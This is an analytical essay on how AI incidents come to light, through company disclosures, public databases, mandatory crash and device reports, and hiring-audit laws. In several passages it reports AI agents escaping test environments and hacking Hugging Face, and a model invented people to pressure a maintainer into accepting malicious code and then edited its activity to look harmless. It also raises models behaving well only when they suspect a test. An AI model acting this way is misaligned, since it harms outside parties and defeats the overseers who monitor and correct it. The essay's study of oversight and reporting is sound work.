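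Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could easily have worked out what happened alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company could not tell from it who owned the agents. OpenAI knew whose agents they were but not what they had done to Hugging Face. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later revised how long the intrusion had lasted, to about two and a half days inside its own systems.

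OpenAI's report also describes how staff responded to the earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity on the company's network to a hacking test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They shut it down and tightened access. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not then know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

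OpenAI's monitoring produced information at least three times before the attack. Staff acted on some of it by fixing individual faults, but they let the tests continue. After the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. It has promised stricter isolation of its test systems, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and a central team for handling incidents.

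OpenAI also reports that, in a later test, agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This offers some reassurance about its public products, but OpenAI ran the test itself, knowing what it was looking for, and the usual safeguards had been off where the incident happened. According to Axios, OpenAI also found evidence that its own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. This finding deserves more trust because it is less flattering to the company.

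### The gap in California's law

OpenAI is based in California, but state officials said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because nobody was hurt, and SB 53 covers few events that cause no death or injury.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His November recommendations to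 expand incident reporting responded to the same concerns.

A wider definition that covered the attack would not by itself have brought the news any sooner. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report, and OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the attack.

A duty to report near misses could have done more, depending on which event had to be reported. A 15-day deadline for reporting the compromise OpenAI found on 5 July would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's planned 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, the day the agents got out again. The best opportunity came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. A report within 15 days would have reached the state a month before the attack. But the team would have had to recognise the event as reportable, and someone at the state would have had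 to understand the report and ask OpenAI to stop.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

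The lawyers' argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to sell. But research is usually exempted because it affects nobody outside the laboratory, and these agents broke into another company's live systems. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act. If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to report on the models it sells but not on a more capable one it tests in private.

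### Two accounts of a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. It ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs.

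Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the exercise 43 times. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

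AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. In a report published a week later, AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task description had also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was described correctly.

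Anthropic's first response focused on the test. The company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" AI agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was much more critical of its model. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic described the behaviour as severe.

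Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst run in detail and then the other eight. AISI's researchers focused more on why the model had acted as it did, and recreated the exercise as a simulation to find out (AISI, 2026).

AISI and Anthropic had opposite reasons to slant their accounts. AISI had designed the test, so it looked better if the model was to blame, while Anthropic looked better if the test was. But AISI admitted mistakes in the set-up, and Anthropic admitted how serious its model's behaviour was. Readers can be fairly confident of both points because each admission went against the organisation's own interest. Both also give the same count of nine runs in 43, but they worked from the same records, so the agreement mainly rules out a miscount or an attempt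 to hide runs.

AISI's experiments also tested the excuse that Mythos 5 thought everything was simulated, which a single account might not have ruled out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often did reason this way but gave invalid grounds for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its attacks. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

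According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), accounts differ on whether newer models behaved better in the exercise because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Better training should also make the models safer in real use, whereas a model that behaves only when it suspects a test could be as dangerous as before. Anthropic sells the newer models and would benefit if training were the explanation. A reader of only one account could easily take its explanation as settled.

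No law seems to have required AISI to report any of this. The information came from its monitoring, and its staff had the power to stop the runs and did so, but it was the maintainer who kept the malicious code out.

The incident also led AISI to build a fully simulated test for the same behaviour, which it ran on another developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before that model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two of its predecessors, again with its filters off. By contrast, nobody produced a comparable check for other suppliers after Replit's agent deleted a customer's database. AISI's test did not establish what should happen to a model that does badly, and the decision to release GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's.

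### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. One section covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and prepare for a dangerous ability, and Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for such a speed-up.

METR, the non-profit evaluator that helped investigate the OpenAI incident, has reviewed this section more than once. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

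In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

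The public statement was therefore true of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

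METR based its estimate on unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR's access on this subject was close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2, but it did not audit the whole company.

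METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

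Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it said the material could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and arguably good if faster AI development is itself the danger, but it would also apply to a great deal of evidence that the company might find embarrassing.

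METR negotiated some protection for readers. It could give its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore rely on METR's statement that it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which a company with full control would probably have preferred to leave out. They can be fairly confident that progress had sped up, since nearly all the estimates show this, but less confident that its pace had doubled.

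Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do another review, which could make any reviewer a little more cautious, even an unpaid one that has already published two critical reviews.

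A second reader with full access to the audit would help, most obviously a regulator. But under the Illinois Act, state officials will receive only the redacted copy, which leaves them no better informed than the public. The companies that have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December could improve on this by agreeing to let someone in government read the whole report.

In this case the rule was Anthropic's own policy. The policy produced information, and METR's review produced more and better information. Five days after METR published, Anthropic acted, at least on paper. It stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but Anthropic's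 models had also kept improving since August, so the company might have reached the same decision without METR.

### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

People who favour voluntary disclosure can point out that the public knows all of this although the law required companies to disclose little of it. The accounts are also probably more informative than a compulsory form would have been. OpenAI admitted that it overrode its testers in 2025 and missed warnings in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside firm's test environment connected them to the internet.

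However, outsiders already had some of the evidence in all four main cases. Millions of people had used the flattering model, Hugging Face had found the intruders in its own systems, AISI had run the British test, and METR had read the private report. This limited the companies' ability to stay silent. Information that only the companies had generally took longer to become public. The public learned of the British incident a week after AISI discovered it, but took about three months to learn that OpenAI's staff had seen an agent on the internet without permission in May, and about as long to learn how unsure Anthropic had been in August.

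Anthropic's three incidents are better evidence for voluntary disclosure because the company reported them itself. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's admission, when other developers had good reason to expect questions about their own tests. A similar incident at Meta became public through a news report, which AISI cites alongside the others. People outside the companies don't know how many other incidents there were.

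The companies also decide how much time and access outside investigators get. OpenAI gave its investigators six days. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has at least eight weeks to investigate the company's three incidents, can read transcripts from outside the period in question, and can receive confidential information from employees. Anthropic's terms are much better, but nothing obliges other companies to match them.

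These cases suggest that voluntary disclosure helps explain how failures happened but often comes too late to help prevent the next one. It may also become less common, because companies that disclose incidents can face investigations as a result. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate two companies that disclosed their incidents, and OpenAI faces several American inquiries as well. These may be entirely justified, but a developer that has kept a similar incident to itself faces none of them. A legal duty to report would at least make it risky for developers to withhold incidents too.

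## Counts of many incidents: public databases and mandatory reports

Case reports can explain how OpenAI or Cruise missed a warning, but finding out how often companies miss one requires counting incidents. Researchers mostly count entries in public databases, which come largely from the news. Regulators of cars and medical devices also have reports of certain events that companies in those industries must file by law.

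### How cases reach the public databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to include it. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm, or nearly did. The travel insurer case would qualify if a newspaper reported it, because the customer relied on the chatbot and lost money. A case in which a customer got the same wrong answer but then checked the policy probably would not.

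Editors count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They can include an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but they usually leave it out if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains few examples of built-in safeguards that worked, and nobody can use it to calculate how often such safeguards work.

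The editors also depend on what people choose to publish. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent cases from wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language news, and to underrepresent cases from inside private organisations or from routine administration. They warn that a country or industry with no records may still have had incidents.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to identify events. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the events that involve AI and caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards). The OECD was still developing a way for the public to submit cases, so events that no news outlet covered did not appear.

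The monitor can also count one event twice, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after an accident could become a new incident, whereas editors of the AI Incident Database would add it to the old one. The monitor also writes its summary when it first adds an event, which may be why the PocketOS entry is out of date.

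The OECD monitor listed about 14,857 incidents and hazards in May 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two use different definitions and methods, so this doesn't mean the OECD found ten times as much harm.

Trends are hard to interpret too. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the share can fall while the number of incidents rises. If incidents rose from 100 among 10,000 AI news events one year to 200 among 40,000 the next, their number would double but their share would halve. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also measures shares of media coverage, so it is better evidence of what journalists write about than of which harms are becoming more common.

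### Do companies monitor their systems?

Public databases can't give a rate of failure, but researchers have tried to use them to see whether companies had accountability measures in place when something went wrong. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and removed older cases, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other less relevant material, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to look for signs that the companies had taken the measures set out in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

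The researchers found no evidence in 77.1% of the incidents of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. Companies discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and other outsiders brought the other 456 to light. The researchers classed 87.5% of the 24 as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the 456.

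The 77.1% figure is a poor measure of how many companies fail to monitor their AI. The software searched news reports and database entries for keywords, but journalists seldom describe a company's monitoring. If the newspaper hadn't learned of the clerk's email, the software would probably have counted the insurer that re-checked 200 rejected claims a month as having no monitoring.

The researchers did treat missing information more carefully under the GDPR, putting 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered in a separate category for insufficient evidence. But they also report that 99.6% of incidents showed no sign of a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires before some uses of personal data. Companies don't have to publish these assessments, so even if every company had done one, few news stories would have mentioned it.

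Timing is also a problem, because Article 72 could not bind anyone before August 2026 and Mumtaz and colleagues published in May. Some of the companies may have monitored their systems badly, but none was breaking that rule.

The contrast between 87.5% and 5.3% is partly a result of how compliance was measured. The software classified companies as complying with Article 72 or not based on monitoring keywords and how the incident came to light, so a company that found the incident itself already showed one sign of compliance. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the group of 24 is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, but they don't discuss this overlap between detection and the measure of compliance.

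The comparison under the US framework is somewhat fairer because it also counts things that don't depend on who found the incident, such as whether the company withdrew the system. The gap was much smaller under this framework. Of the incidents that companies found themselves, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with it, compared with 58.1% of the others.

The finding that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents also needs care, because a company that finds and fixes a fault usually has no reason to publicise it. Suppose companies find 900 of 1,000 incidents and five of those become public, while outsiders find the other 100 and 95 of those become public. In a database of the 100 public incidents, companies would have found 5%, although they found 90% of all incidents.

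*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal log, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, and automated monitors detected the rest. Those people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so outsiders must have reported less than 38.3%.

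That is still high for Microsoft, where people reported only 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues say this is likely because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Such tools can easily detect when a service slows down or stops, but users often had to report wrong answers. The monitors for the AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

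Most of these incidents were probably slow or failed services that hurt nobody, so the 38.3% doesn't apply directly to the harms that concern lawmakers. Microsoft also has more monitoring staff and tools than most companies that use AI. But the study suggests that even a company with good automated monitoring needs an easy way for customers to report bad answers, and a law could require one.

### What happens after an incident

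Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to incidents rather than the safeguards that came before them. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections (the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC), with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to list what companies, courts and others reportedly did after each incident. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries, and the researchers classified all but nine of these.

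They began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, which covers governance, technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and transparency. They added four categories for responses in the articles that didn't fit the list well: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The final scheme has 32 subcategories, and an entry can have up to five.

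The most common response was an investigation, which appeared in about a third of the classified entries. Reporting the incident was almost as common. Court and regulatory action came next in the OECD entries. Denial made up only about 1% of the labels, but Popchanovska and colleagues think this is too low, because journalists rarely have anything to write about when a company stays silent. Lawsuits and fines are probably overrepresented because they do give journalists something to write about.

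To test the labels, two people independently classified 300 entries. They agreed well on individual labels, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 entries. The language model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other, so its labels are about as reliable as a person's. Neither the people nor the model had definitions of the categories, only their names, which may explain some of the disagreement.

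These figures help answer the third of the four questions, whether anyone with power acted, but they usually cover only what was reported in the first article linked to each entry. A recall six months later would usually be missing. Some responses were only promises. The news site CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, and a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again. The study doesn't address the fourth question, whether a response changed the outcome.

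### Crash reports for automated vehicles

A reporting law can produce a more complete count, because companies must report events whether or not a journalist notices them. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The rule covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

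This order required Cruise to report within a day. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 removed that deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and until the middle of the following month to report less serious ones. The table applies the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), to invented events.

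| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Within five days |
| A robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, causing $3,000 of damage but no injuries | Monthly |
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Monthly |
| Another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi, causing $600 of damage | None |
| A car using driver assistance dents a parked car, with no injuries and no airbag opening | None |
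| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone | None |

These criteria leave companies little room for interpretation. It is easy to tell whether an airbag opened, whereas a developer can argue about whether an AI system caused "serious harm to property". A company must also report a crash it learns of from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even before it has checked the facts.

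The order's main gap is that it doesn't cover dangerous behaviour unless it causes a crash. NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. But in July 2026 the head of the agency described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance can cause a death without any collision. In November, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix had worked, because Waymo's robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses. The agency has to rely on other sources, such as complaints and the news, to learn about problems like these.

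The public files, which ran to 15 May 2026 in the latest release, also omit some useful details. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes stopped after an update. They also can't easily compare figures from before and after June 2025, because a drop might only mean that companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

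NHTSA estimates that the reports take companies 19,208 hours a year, equal to about ten full-time workers across the industry. The agency describes the order as an early-warning system and not as a way to compare companies, and the order seems to provide early warning reasonably well. In May 2026 the agency began investigating Avride, which was testing self-driving cars in Texas with a person in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes, only one of which involved an injury, a minor one. Many followed a similar pattern, such as the Avride car changing lanes into the path of another vehicle. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

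Avride said its number of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. This may be true, but the crash reports alone can't confirm it, because companies don't have to give NHTSA their mileage or fleet size. The agency didn't need a crash rate to spot a recurring fault, but it would need one to judge whether Avride's cars were more dangerous than a competitor's.

### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools for diagnosis and treatment as medical devices. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Some near misses are therefore reportable, unlike under the crash order. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

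Mandatory reporting depends on somebody noticing that the device went wrong. A doctor can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but nothing shows her that an AI tool has overlooked a tumour. She may learn of the tumour a year later and never connect it with the scan. Even if the reporting duty had covered Epic's sepsis predictor, it would probably have produced few reports, because a patient the model missed looked like any other patient with sepsis.

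The FDA's form also suits physical devices better than software. It has fields such as serial and lot number, which help to trace a batch of faulty pumps. An AI tool that works as designed can still perform badly at some hospitals, as Epic's did, with no broken part to report. For such tools, checks like the University of Michigan's would reveal more than waiting for reports. As with cars, the reports don't show how many patients a device was used on.

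### The missing denominator

Suppose company A reports 40 incidents in 10 million uses of its chatbot, and company B reports 10 incidents in 1 million uses. B has a quarter as many incidents, but its rate is two and a half times as high: 10 per million uses, compared with 4 for A. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two chatbots were equally safe, B would be expected to have about five of the 50 incidents, and the probability of its having 10 or more would be about 1%.

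Public databases record incidents but not how often each system was used, so ranking companies by their number of entries tends to put those with the most customers at the top. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a figure for each system's usage.

Lawmakers could require companies to report the number of uses along with their incidents, but they would have to define a use. If each use of company A's product is one question and each use of company B's is a task with 20 steps, then A's 4 incidents per million uses are also 4 per million steps, while B's 10 per million uses are 0.5 per million steps. B looks more dangerous per use, but A looks eight times as dangerous per step. Counting miles driven has a similar weakness, because a mile on an empty motorway is easier than a mile in a city centre. The best measure depends on the harm,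 so a regulator might ask for two or three and publish them all.

Even a good denominator can't correct for incidents that a company never noticed. Suppose companies C and D each have a product that is used 1 million times. C's product causes 20 incidents, and C monitors it thoroughly and finds 18 of them. D's product causes 50, but D finds only 10. C therefore reports 18 incidents per million uses and D reports 10, so C looks worse even though its product is safer. If D improved its monitoring and found 45, its reported rate would more than quadruple even though its product was no more dangerous than before.

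NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a company with better data may report more crashes. Some cars send detailed data to their manufacturer immediately after a crash, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them. If customers or regulators punish companies for reporting many crashes, a company can lower its count by looking for them less carefully. A regulator that wants honest reports should therefore be slow to treat a rise in reports as a sign that safety is getting worse, particularly just after a company has improved its monitoring.

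It is safer to compare companies on events that outsiders would notice anyway, such as deaths and hospital admissions. For lesser harms, a regulator could estimate how many incidents a company misses by comparing two sources, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's monitors find 60 incidents, its customers complain about 50, and 30 are on both lists. The monitors caught 30 of the 50 incidents that customers complained about, or 60%. If they caught 60% of all incidents, there were 100 in total, and 20 of those are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because subtle faults are more likely than obvious ones to escape both the monitors and the customers.

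## Tests of required audits: compliance studies and a randomised trial

Audits should be easier to count than incidents, because a law can require companies to publish them. New York City has required this since July 2023 for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Its Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024).

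An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

Suppose an employer uses software to select applicants for interviews. It selects 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%). The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so women get an "impact ratio" of 30/40, or 0.75, and men get 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

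US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it or any other minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it might face a discrimination suit under another law.

A good ratio does not mean that the software chooses well, since an employer that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a ratio of about 1. The ratio also does not show how many people the auditor counted. If the software passed 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio would be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The required calculation covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability.

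When software scores applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men did, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out. Suppose another 50 women had applied in the first example without stating their sex. The true ratio would be 0.6 if none of them passed and 1 if 40 did.

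*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, all the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where audits gave the number missing, the researchers calculated how much those applicants could have changed the results. In the worst case, with all the missing applicants in a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this case is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

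The data may not come from the employer that posts the audit. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, was the employer's own. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real records. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator, which show nothing about how the software treats people.

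### 18 audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. Among the 267 with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The search can't establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as work experience is therefore outside the law, but would be covered if it gave the score slightly more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights it uses.

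Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a missing audit that an outsider can't classify as legal or illegal. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. Someone checking that company's website could not distinguish this change in behaviour from ignoring the law.

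The sample came mostly from companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But the later, wider search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Some employers may have commissioned audits without publishing them. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and publishing a bad result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and interviewees thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold.

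The published audits looked much better than that. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a different collection, report that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If 5% of ratios were low and each audit had 15 of them, about half of all audits would contain a low one. Neither figure covers the unpublished audits.

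A lawmaker could fix part of this at fairly low cost by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short signed statement of whether it uses hiring software, which product it uses and, if it claims an exemption, the reason. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of the audits themselves. Adding the exemption claims to it would give researchers the denominator they lacked and give the enforcing agency a list of claims to check.

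### An audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

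Few rejected applicants would know to complain, and those who tried could easily fail. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Some of the 17 might prove not to be problems, but the gap is too large to be only a difference of opinion. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

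The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their software where appropriate. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients. Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. Around the time of a City Council hearing in October, he set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The council has separately ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

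More staff and a determined commissioner make enforcement more likely, but they don't show that employers have changed anything. When Gerchick and colleagues published in mid-2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena power. If the department can use it to ask a random sample of employers how they weigh their software's scores, it could learn how many covered tools nobody has audited, which 155 students could not find out.

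### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether a different kind of audit would work better, which none of the New York studies could do. They ran the test with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI auditors. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

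The audit system still worked badly. Taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, and some auditors would reportedly supply a report for 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements at all.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

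- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work.
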